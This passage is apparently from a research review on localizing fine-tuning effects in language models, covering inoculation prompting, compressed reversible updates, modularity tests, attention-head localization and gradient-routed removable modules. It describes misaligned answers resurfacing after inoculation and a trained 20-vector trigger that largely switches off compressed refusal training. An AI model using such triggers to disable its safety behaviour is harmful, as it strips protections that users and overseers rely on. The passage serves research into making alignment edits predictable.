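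Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, reduced these leaks with a small set of clean examples, which show the wanted trait without the unwanted one. Clean examples made up only 5 per cent of the data, so the team repeated them until they filled a quarter of the training run. The team paired the clean examples with varied ordinary prompts and used the inoculation prompt for everything else. In all six experiments, the unwanted trait leaked less than with ordinary inoculation, and on average the models kept more of the wanted trait. Repeating the clean examples under the inoculation prompt helped less, so the varied prompts contributed to the improvement.

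The clean set has to be reliable. Dymkiewicz and colleagues found that labelling flawed examples as clean increased leakage considerably, while labelling clean examples as flawed had little effect. Inoculating a doubtful example is therefore safer than treating it as clean, although an explicit request could still bring out the unwanted trait.

Developers can look at the model's activations to find the remaining triggers. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, inoculated a 7-billion-weight Qwen model against several kinds of harmful advice. It gave misaligned answers 1.2 per cent of the time with no system prompt and 48.1 per cent with the malicious one, although that prompt asks for malice. For each test prompt, they then measured how similar the model's activations just before it answered were to the average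 during training. This similarity had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the misalignment rate, compared with 0.67 for the similarity of the prompts' text.

The gap was larger for a model inoculated against writing in capitals, where the correlations were 0.90 and −0.24. A developer could use this measure to decide which prompts to test first, but someone still has to think of the prompts. Kwon and colleagues also note that the correlation doesn't show that similar activations cause the behaviour to return.

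### Compressing a behaviour into a removable part

Lin, He and colleagues (2026), in *Crafting Reversible SFT Behaviors in Large Language Models*, let ordinary fine-tuning spread through the network and then compressed the result. They write each weight matrix as

W = W₀ + M ⊙ ΔW,

where W₀ is the original matrix, ΔW is the change from fine-tuning, and M is a mask of zeros and ones that multiplies ΔW entry by entry. Further training closes as much of the mask as possible, by setting whole rows and columns to zero, while keeping the task loss below a chosen limit. It also adjusts ΔW, so the remaining changes can take over work from the ones it removes. Wherever the mask is zero, the weight returns exactly to its original value.

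They tested three behaviours in four models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights.

| Behaviour | Share of the mask closed | Before compression | After compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "I don't know" | 38–78% | 100% of answers | 97.5–100% of answers |
| Refusing harmful requests | 59–84% | 94–100% refused | 88.5–98% refused |
| Writing like Shakespeare (score out of 5) | 30–55% | 0.79–1.75 | 0.26–1.18 |

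Style was the hardest behaviour to compress, and the models lost much of it, which makes sense if style depends on small changes throughout the network. Even in the best case, about a sixth of the mask stayed open, which is too much to call the result a small module.

Some evidence suggests that compression reduces side effects. On a test of general knowledge, all four models trained to refuse harmful requests scored closer to their original scores after compression than before. Mistral-7B's score fell from 59.8 to 50.1 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning and recovered to 57.0 per cent after compression. But Lin and colleagues didn't test for broad changes in behaviour such as emergent misalignment.

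They mainly wanted to make the behaviour reversible while the model is running. They trained a trigger, a sequence of 20 vectors placed before the prompt, to make the compressed part produce the same activations as the original model. With the trigger, Vicuna-7B's refusal rate fell from 98 to 74.5 per cent, close to the original 76.5. Mistral-7B's fell from 97.5 to 69 per cent, still far above the original 25.5. In all six comparisons, the trigger brought compressed models closer to the original than it brought uncompressed ones. A developer who has kept the original weights can undo any fine-tuning by loading them again, so the trigger is useful mainly when changing the weights is impractical.

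This locality makes safety training easier to attack, because a refusal habit becomes easy to switch off. Lin and colleagues therefore suggest leaving safety updates spread out, or not releasing the compressed model. An attacker would need the model's weights to build the trigger, though, and could probably do more harm with them in other ways.

### Choosing a method and looking for leaks

The methods hold different things fixed, so they call for different checks.

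| Method | What it holds fixed | What can still leak | How to notice a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a located circuit | Weights outside the circuit | Changes to other tasks that use the same components | Retest those tasks and compare with training random components |
| Placing adapters by mechanism | All the original weights | Changes that the adapters pass on to later layers | Compare answers on unrelated subjects with the adapters on and off |
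| Penalizing features | The listed features, approximately | The same trait through unlisted features | Test every checkpoint and repeat the feature search |
| Inoculation prompting | No weights or features | The trait, under prompts that resemble the training context | Test the inoculation prompt, its opposite and the training format, and compare activations |
| Compressing the update | Weights outside the mask | Side effects of the changes that remain | Compare with the original model on unrelated subjects |

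The firm with the legal letters would find most of these methods hard to use. It isn't trying to prevent a specific bad trait, so it can't write an inoculation prompt or choose features to penalize. Compression doesn't require naming a trait, but it worked worst for style, which is much of what the firm wants to teach. Mixing in ordinary data is probably its best option. It should then test the model on unrelated questions, both in the format of its letters and in plain language, because a leak may appear only when a question looks like the training data.

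## Finding modules in networks and building them in

Constraints on an existing model are limited by the structure it learned in training. If the model contains modules, meaning parts that each do one job and can change without affecting the others, a developer could target an update at one of them. Otherwise, the developer could train a new model in a way that encourages modules to form, or design one with modules from the start.

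### Specialization and reuse

A modular network should use different parts for different subtasks (specialization) and the same part whenever a subtask recurs (reuse). Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber designed a test for both in *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2021). They freeze a trained network's weights and attach an on-off switch to each one. Then they train only the switches on one subtask, with a penalty for every weight that stays on. The resulting weight mask shows which weights the network needs for that subtask.

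Suppose a network has learned to add and to multiply. If the masks for the two operations barely overlap, the network is specialized. To test reuse, researchers can have a network add two separate pairs of numbers, each with its own inputs and outputs. A network that reuses its parts should need mostly the same weights for both pairs, since the operation is the same. Csordás and colleagues found that common networks often fail this test.

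If a network had two copies of a skill instead of reusing one, correcting one copy would leave the other unchanged, so the problem would be a missed correction rather than a side effect. However, learning a mask is itself a form of training, and with enough weights to choose from, it could produce a circuit that the network never used.

### Modules that single neurons hide

Even a network with no specialized neurons can be modular. Suppose that two neurons carry two signals, a and b, as

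n₁ = a + b and n₂ = a − b.

Switching off either neuron damages both signals. But the sum n₁ + n₂ depends only on a, and the difference n₁ − n₂ only on b, so removing one of these combinations would leave the other signal intact.

In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) look for such combinations at three levels of strictness. The strictest requires separate neurons for each function. The next allows any rotation of the activations, as in the example above, and the loosest allows directions that are not perpendicular. At each level they learn a matrix Q that turns the activations h into z = Qh, with one block of z for each of the two functions and a third for everything else. Then they set one block to zero, convert back with Q⁻¹, and test what the network can still do. The two functions are separate if zeroing the first block impairs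 only the first function and zeroing the second impairs only the second, a pattern neuroscientists call a double dissociation.

Saha and colleagues tested small recurrent networks trained on 11 cognitive tasks, including responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and reporting the stronger of two stimuli. The table shows how cleanly these two tasks separate, with a score of 0 meaning no double dissociation. Softplus and tanh are functions that turn a neuron's total input into its output.

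| Network | Separate neurons | Rotated directions | Any linear directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Tanh | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |

Someone who tested only neurons would conclude that the tanh network has no modules for these tasks, although it has fairly distinct ones.

The evidence from language models is weaker. Saha and colleagues found one subspace that was good at matching sentences by grammar and another that was good at matching them by meaning. This shows that the two kinds of information are separable, but they didn't remove either subspace to test whether a model would lose one kind and keep the other.

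This kind of module is a better target for steering than for restricted training. A developer can't isolate it by freezing neurons, because every neuron may contribute to it. Restricting the direction of weight changes may not be enough either. When Nadaf prevented the trained matrices from changing along the persona directions, misalignment still emerged almost unchanged.

### Capabilities that depend on a few attention heads

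In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for modules among attention heads. Testing heads one at a time is slow, so they switched off many random sets of heads and recorded the model's score each time. They then fitted

y = Φx + ε,

where y lists the changes in score, Φ records which heads were off, x is the effect of each head, and ε is the error. The fitting method favours solutions in which most heads have no effect. For maths in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 1,024 heads, this took 100 evaluations, compared with 5,120 for a step-by-step search that did slightly more damage.

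They applied the method to six models with 1 to 14 billion weights. Switching off the five heads most important for maths lowered scores on school maths problems by 23 to 61 points, but the average on four general tests by at most 1.3 points. Code was less localized in the Llama models, where switching off the five most important heads lowered scores by only 7 to 12 points. In Llama 3.1 8B, switching off two heads caused most of the loss in maths. Earlier research had found that one of them tends to attend to the first number in a calculation and the other to the second.

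These heads are necessary for maths but not sufficient. When Bair and colleagues kept the task-specific heads and switched off most of the others, the model performed badly. The heads may therefore be a bottleneck in a much larger mechanism, so there is little reason to expect training on maths to change only them. Chen and colleagues' arithmetic experiments also suggest this, since training the located components worked about as well as training random ones.

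Some heads matter for almost every task. Switching off one head in the second layer of Llama 3.1 8B lowered maths scores by 81 points, code by 63 and the general tests by 38. Bair and colleagues call these universal heads and excluded them before measuring how specific the other heads were. Their results therefore show that specialized parts exist, but not that the whole model divides neatly into them.

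Researchers can also easily misjudge what a head does. In two smaller Llama models, switching off one head reduced scores to the level of guessing on both a test of hazardous knowledge and MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while scores on other language tests held up. Both affected tests are multiple choice, so the head probably helps with that format. A developer who removed it and checked only the hazardous-knowledge test might wrongly conclude that the model had lost that knowledge.

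### Sparse fine-tuning and language modules

Developers sometimes fine-tune a multilingual model by letting each language's data change only that language's part of the network. Choenni, Shutova and Garrette (2023), in *Examining Modularity in Multilingual LMs via Language-Specialized Subnetworks*, tested whether this makes the model more modular. For each language, they removed the least important attention heads until accuracy fell to 95 per cent of its original level, and treated the remaining heads as that language's subnetwork.

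To measure specialization, they asked which training examples had helped the model with each test example. Their measure compares the gradients of the training and test examples at several checkpoints, much like the formula for how a gradient step on one input affects another. A subnetwork counts as specialized if most of the helpful training examples are in its own language.

Some specialization was already present after ordinary fine-tuning. Switching from the full model to a language's subnetwork usually raised the share of helpful examples that were in that language, by up to 8 percentage points. Sparse fine-tuning, in which each language could update only its own subnetwork, did not reliably increase specialization, which fell for Korean on a paraphrase task and for Chinese, French and Spanish on product reviews. Accuracy still improved. On the paraphrase task, the subnetworks scored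 78.4 per cent after sparse fine-tuning and 74.8 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning.

Random subnetworks became by far the most specialized, but they averaged only about 56 per cent accuracy on a yes-or-no task. For the English subnetwork, 97 per cent of the helpful examples were in English. Choenni and colleagues conclude that much of the benefit of sparse fine-tuning comes from useful sharing between languages. So restricting where an update goes is not enough to create good modules, and the most isolated parts may be isolated because they failed to learn from one another.

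### Making modules compete

Training can also encourage a network to form modules without anyone deciding what each one should do. Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, divide a layer of an image classifier into groups of neurons. For each image, only the group with the strongest response stays active. The training loss is

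L = L_task + α[average H(q) − H(q̄)],

where q gives each group's share of the response to one image, q̄ is the average of q over a batch, and H is entropy, a measure of how evenly the shares are spread.

With four groups, H ranges from 0, when one group has the whole share, to ln 4, or about 1.39. If every image strongly activates one group and the images divide evenly among the groups, the expression in brackets is 0 − 1.39 = −1.39, its lowest value. The expression is 0 if one group handles every image (0 − 0) or if all the groups respond equally to every image (1.39 − 1.39). The loss therefore favours assigning each image clearly to one group while using all the groups across the images.

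Accuracy on images from 100 classes was 57.8 per cent, compared with 58.8 for an ordinary network. The chosen group was also much more informative about the image's class, with mutual information of 0.65, compared with 0.04 in the ordinary network and a possible maximum of 1.39.

Switching off groups gave a more mixed result. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell for the classes that mainly used the switched-off group and for all other classes.

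| Layer and network | Classes that used the group | Other classes |
|---|---|---|
| Second layer, ordinary | 32.2 | 21.6 |
| Second layer, competitive | 22.4 | 11.4 |
| Third layer, ordinary | 19.9 | 13.1 |
| Third layer, competitive | 27.3 | 9.2 |

Competition made the damage much more specific in the third layer. In the second layer, the gap between the columns is about 11 points for both networks, even though the mutual information there had risen 18-fold. Knowing which inputs activate a module is therefore a poor substitute for testing what happens without it.

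Switching off the losing groups during training was also necessary. When Rossigneux and Haroun left all the groups active, the groups still came to favour different classes, but they worked poorly alone because each had learned to rely on the others. An earlier method instead penalized connections between groups of neurons, which separated the weights but did not reliably make the groups specialize in different tasks.

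### Noise and sparse weights

Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, found that the right kind of noise can produce modules. They trained small networks to compute four unrelated functions, each of a different input. An ordinary network can mix the inputs in its early layers and separate them again later. It can still get the right answer if one neuron subtracts the irrelevant contribution that another adds.

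Noise makes this strategy work less well because the two contributions no longer cancel exactly. The networks formed four separate pathways when the noise was larger in more active neurons, but not when it was the same size in every neuron. A penalty without noise had a similar effect. This penalty is the sum, over all connections, of the squared weight times the squared activity of the sending neuron. Ordinary penalties on the size of the weights did not produce modules.

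This kind of training also let the networks mix inputs when necessary. When the task required combining two of the inputs before applying the functions, the network mixed them in its first layer and kept the four pathways separate after that.

The method has two drawbacks. Stronger noise made the networks more modular but less accurate, although the penalty is meant to avoid that trade-off. More seriously, the amount of data needed grew exponentially with the number of independent inputs. Qian and colleagues argue that the network needs enough nearby examples to tell that an input has no effect on a given output. By their estimate, doubling the number of inputs would roughly square the amount of data needed. Ordinary text certainly has more than four independent factors, though nobody knows how many.

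Gao and colleagues took a more direct approach in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), training language models in which most weights are zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. This makes the model itself sparse, whereas a sparse update changes few weights in a dense model. The circuits for simple tasks became small enough for people to understand, but sparsity made models of a given size less capable. Larger models improved the trade-off between capability and interpretability, but keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remained difficult. Readable circuits would help a developer identify a mechanism before changing it, but different tasks could still share circuits.

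### Gradient routing and removable modules

The most developed method for building modules into a language model is gradient routing, which uses labels on the training data to control which weights each example updates. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) uses it in a system called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules). GRAM is meant to let developers offer a capability such as virology to trusted users and withhold it from everyone else, without training a separate model for each group.

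GRAM adds a small module for each restricted subject to the MLP in every layer. The layer's output becomes

h_out = E₁(h_in) + Σᵢ mᵢEᵢ(h_in),

where E₁ is the main MLP, the sum covers the added modules, and mᵢ is 1 if module i is on and 0 if it is off. Training works as follows:

1. For a text about virology, the virology module and the rest of the network both process the text. The virology module always learns from it, but the shared weights learn from it only some of the time.
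2. For a general text, the shared weights learn. Some of the time, a randomly chosen module is also on and learns too, so that the model gets used to working with it.
3. After training, the developer removes virology by setting that module's m to 0.

Roland and colleagues score their models against an ordinary model trained on everything. A score of 0.77 on a subject means that the model predicts text on that subject as well as the ordinary model did after 77 per cent of its training. The table shows results for small models trained on children's stories, with four story topics as the removable subjects. The last column shows the score on removed topics after brief retraining on examples of them.

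| Method | General stories | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate model for each set of topics | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA adapters on a shared model | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Unlearning after training | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM closely matches separate models that never saw the removed topics, while unlearning is almost fully reversible. A model can score 0.77 on a topic it hasn't learned because it can predict much of the text without knowing the topic. A story about aliens, for example, uses mostly the same language as any other story.

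The method also worked for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp in a model with 800 million weights. As models grew from 50 million to 5 billion weights, they did relatively worse on the removed subjects. GRAM can cover five combinations of subjects with one training run instead of the five needed to train separate models. Each active module makes the MLPs about 10 per cent larger, so storing all four adds about 40 per cent. LoRA adapters did about as well in these larger tests, although GRAM worked better with several modules on at once.

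GRAM's clearest advantage came when half of the training data had no labels. Its score on removed subjects was 0.60, lower than the 0.85 for data filtering and LoRA, both of which had to treat the unlabelled texts as general data. In GRAM, every part of the network could learn from these texts. Roland and colleagues think that a module that has begun to specialize in virology then learns most of the content of the unlabelled virology texts, but they haven't tested this explanation directly.

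Isolation reduces shared learning. When the shared weights never learned from the restricted topics, the stories model scored 0.69 on removed topics, 0.88 on kept topics and 0.90 on general stories. When the shared weights always learned from them, these scores rose to 0.89, 1.04 and 0.97. Riemer and colleagues described this trade-off between interference and transfer.

### Independent mechanisms in a language model

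In *Can Large Language Models Learn Independent Causal Mechanisms?*, Gendron, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tried to build the principle of independent causal mechanisms into a language model. Their system has two specialized modules and one shared module, all adapted from LLaMA2-7B with LoRA. A router groups inputs by similarity and sends each group to one specialized module, while the shared module processes every input. A penalty reduces the information the shared and specialized modules have in common.

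The modules were not fully independent in either sense of the principle. Training one specialized module can influence the other by changing what the shared module learns. The penalty is meant to weaken this influence. The modules were also not independent in the information sense, because their activations remained correlated, especially on test questions. Gendron and colleagues conclude that all the modules still rely mainly on a general mechanism from LLaMA2's original training.

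Their forgetting experiment is a rare direct comparison of side effects in a modular language model and an ordinary one. They trained both models on ACRE, a set of puzzles about causes, and then on RAVEN, a set of puzzles about patterns. Each set comes in plain language and in symbols. The table shows accuracy on ACRE.

| Model | ACRE puzzles | After training on ACRE | After further training on RAVEN |
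|---|---|---|---|
| Modular | Symbols | 95.0% | 90.1% |
| Ordinary | Symbols | 89.1% | 37.6% |
| Modular | Plain language | 65.3% | 8.9% |
| Ordinary | Plain language | 83.2% | 7.9% |

The modular design protected the ability to solve puzzles written in symbols but gave almost no protection for puzzles in plain language. The modular model also scored higher on RAVEN, so the protection didn't come from learning less. Gendron and colleagues suggest that the RAVEN puzzles did not activate the modules that had learned ACRE, so those modules stayed the same, but the step that combines the modules' outputs changed. If so, the side effect came through a shared part of the network. They trained each model only once, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

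### Whether modules would make alignment edits predictable

A modularity prior is a constraint on a network's design or training that favours separate parts with separate jobs. The argument for using one in alignment is that it would give separate mechanisms separate weights, a condition that the zero-gradient result requires and ordinary language models don't meet. A developer could then specify which module an update should change, freeze the rest, and say in advance which behaviour should stay the same.

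GRAM's design guarantees one such prediction. If an update changes only the virology module, the model with that module off will give the same outputs as before on every input, because none of the weights in use have changed. The same is true of an ordinary LoRA adapter, which a developer can also switch off. Unlike LoRA, GRAM lets the developer remove things the model learned during its original training.

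The guarantee doesn't apply when the module is on. GRAM switches modules on for a whole deployment, not for individual questions, so an updated virology module also processes questions about law. Roland and colleagues found that a module can change performance outside its topic. When they trained each module only on its own story topics, the model scored 0.98 on general stories with all the modules off but 0.87 with one of them on. Training the modules on some general stories as well closed the gap, with both scores at about 0.93. Similarly, Minder and colleagues found that mixing in ordinary text weakens the traces of narrow fine-tuning.

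A more basic objection is that the traits alignment researchers care about may not belong to any one module. Virology makes a good label because most texts have nothing to do with it. But a legal letter, a medical answer and a bug report can all be honest or dishonest, so if a developer routed some examples of honesty to a special module, the shared weights would still learn about honesty from almost everything else. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that a clean separation may be impossible for any method when the capability to remove overlaps heavily with others.

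Honesty might also consist of many separate habits, one for each kind of situation. This is plausible because common networks fail to reuse their parts, and because some alignment training by Kutasov and colleagues improved behaviour only on dilemmas like those in the training data. Editing one habit would then change behaviour in too few situations. If all the habits depend on one mechanism, as some of the research on persona features suggests, editing it would affect behaviour on every subject. A developer would need to know which is true before choosing a module to edit.

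Defenders of modularity can reply that if developers know which module is shared, they can at least tell where broad effects come from. If an update changes a module that every answer uses, the developer knows to test every subject. The developer can also restore that module to its earlier state and see whether the broad change disappears. In an ordinary network, the developer would have to find the mechanism first. Researchers have put a good deal of work into finding it for emergent misalignment and don't yet have a complete answer.

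This reply is stronger when the shared module is more specific. GRAM's shared weights make up most of the model, so learning that a change happened there narrows the search very little. Finding the change in a small module that represented only the speaker's character would be much more informative, but neither GRAM nor Gendron and colleagues' system has such a module.

Neither project tested whether alignment edits have fewer side effects in a modular model. Gendron and colleagues measured the loss of puzzle-solving ability. Roland and colleagues measured how well their models predict text, and they don't know whether later training, such as teaching a model to follow instructions, would strengthen or erode the separation between modules. Scherrer and colleagues found that updates were more local in small causal models, but they gave those models the causal variables in advance.

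To test the proposal, researchers could train a modular and an ordinary model on the same text, then fine-tune both on reckless medical advice. They would update only the medical module in the modular model and only a LoRA adapter of the same size in the ordinary one. If modularity helps, the modular model should learn the bad advice equally well but give fewer misaligned answers on other subjects while its medical module is on. They would also need to repeat the comparison with a trait such as honesty, because a design that isolates medicine might not isolate a trait that affects answers on every subject.
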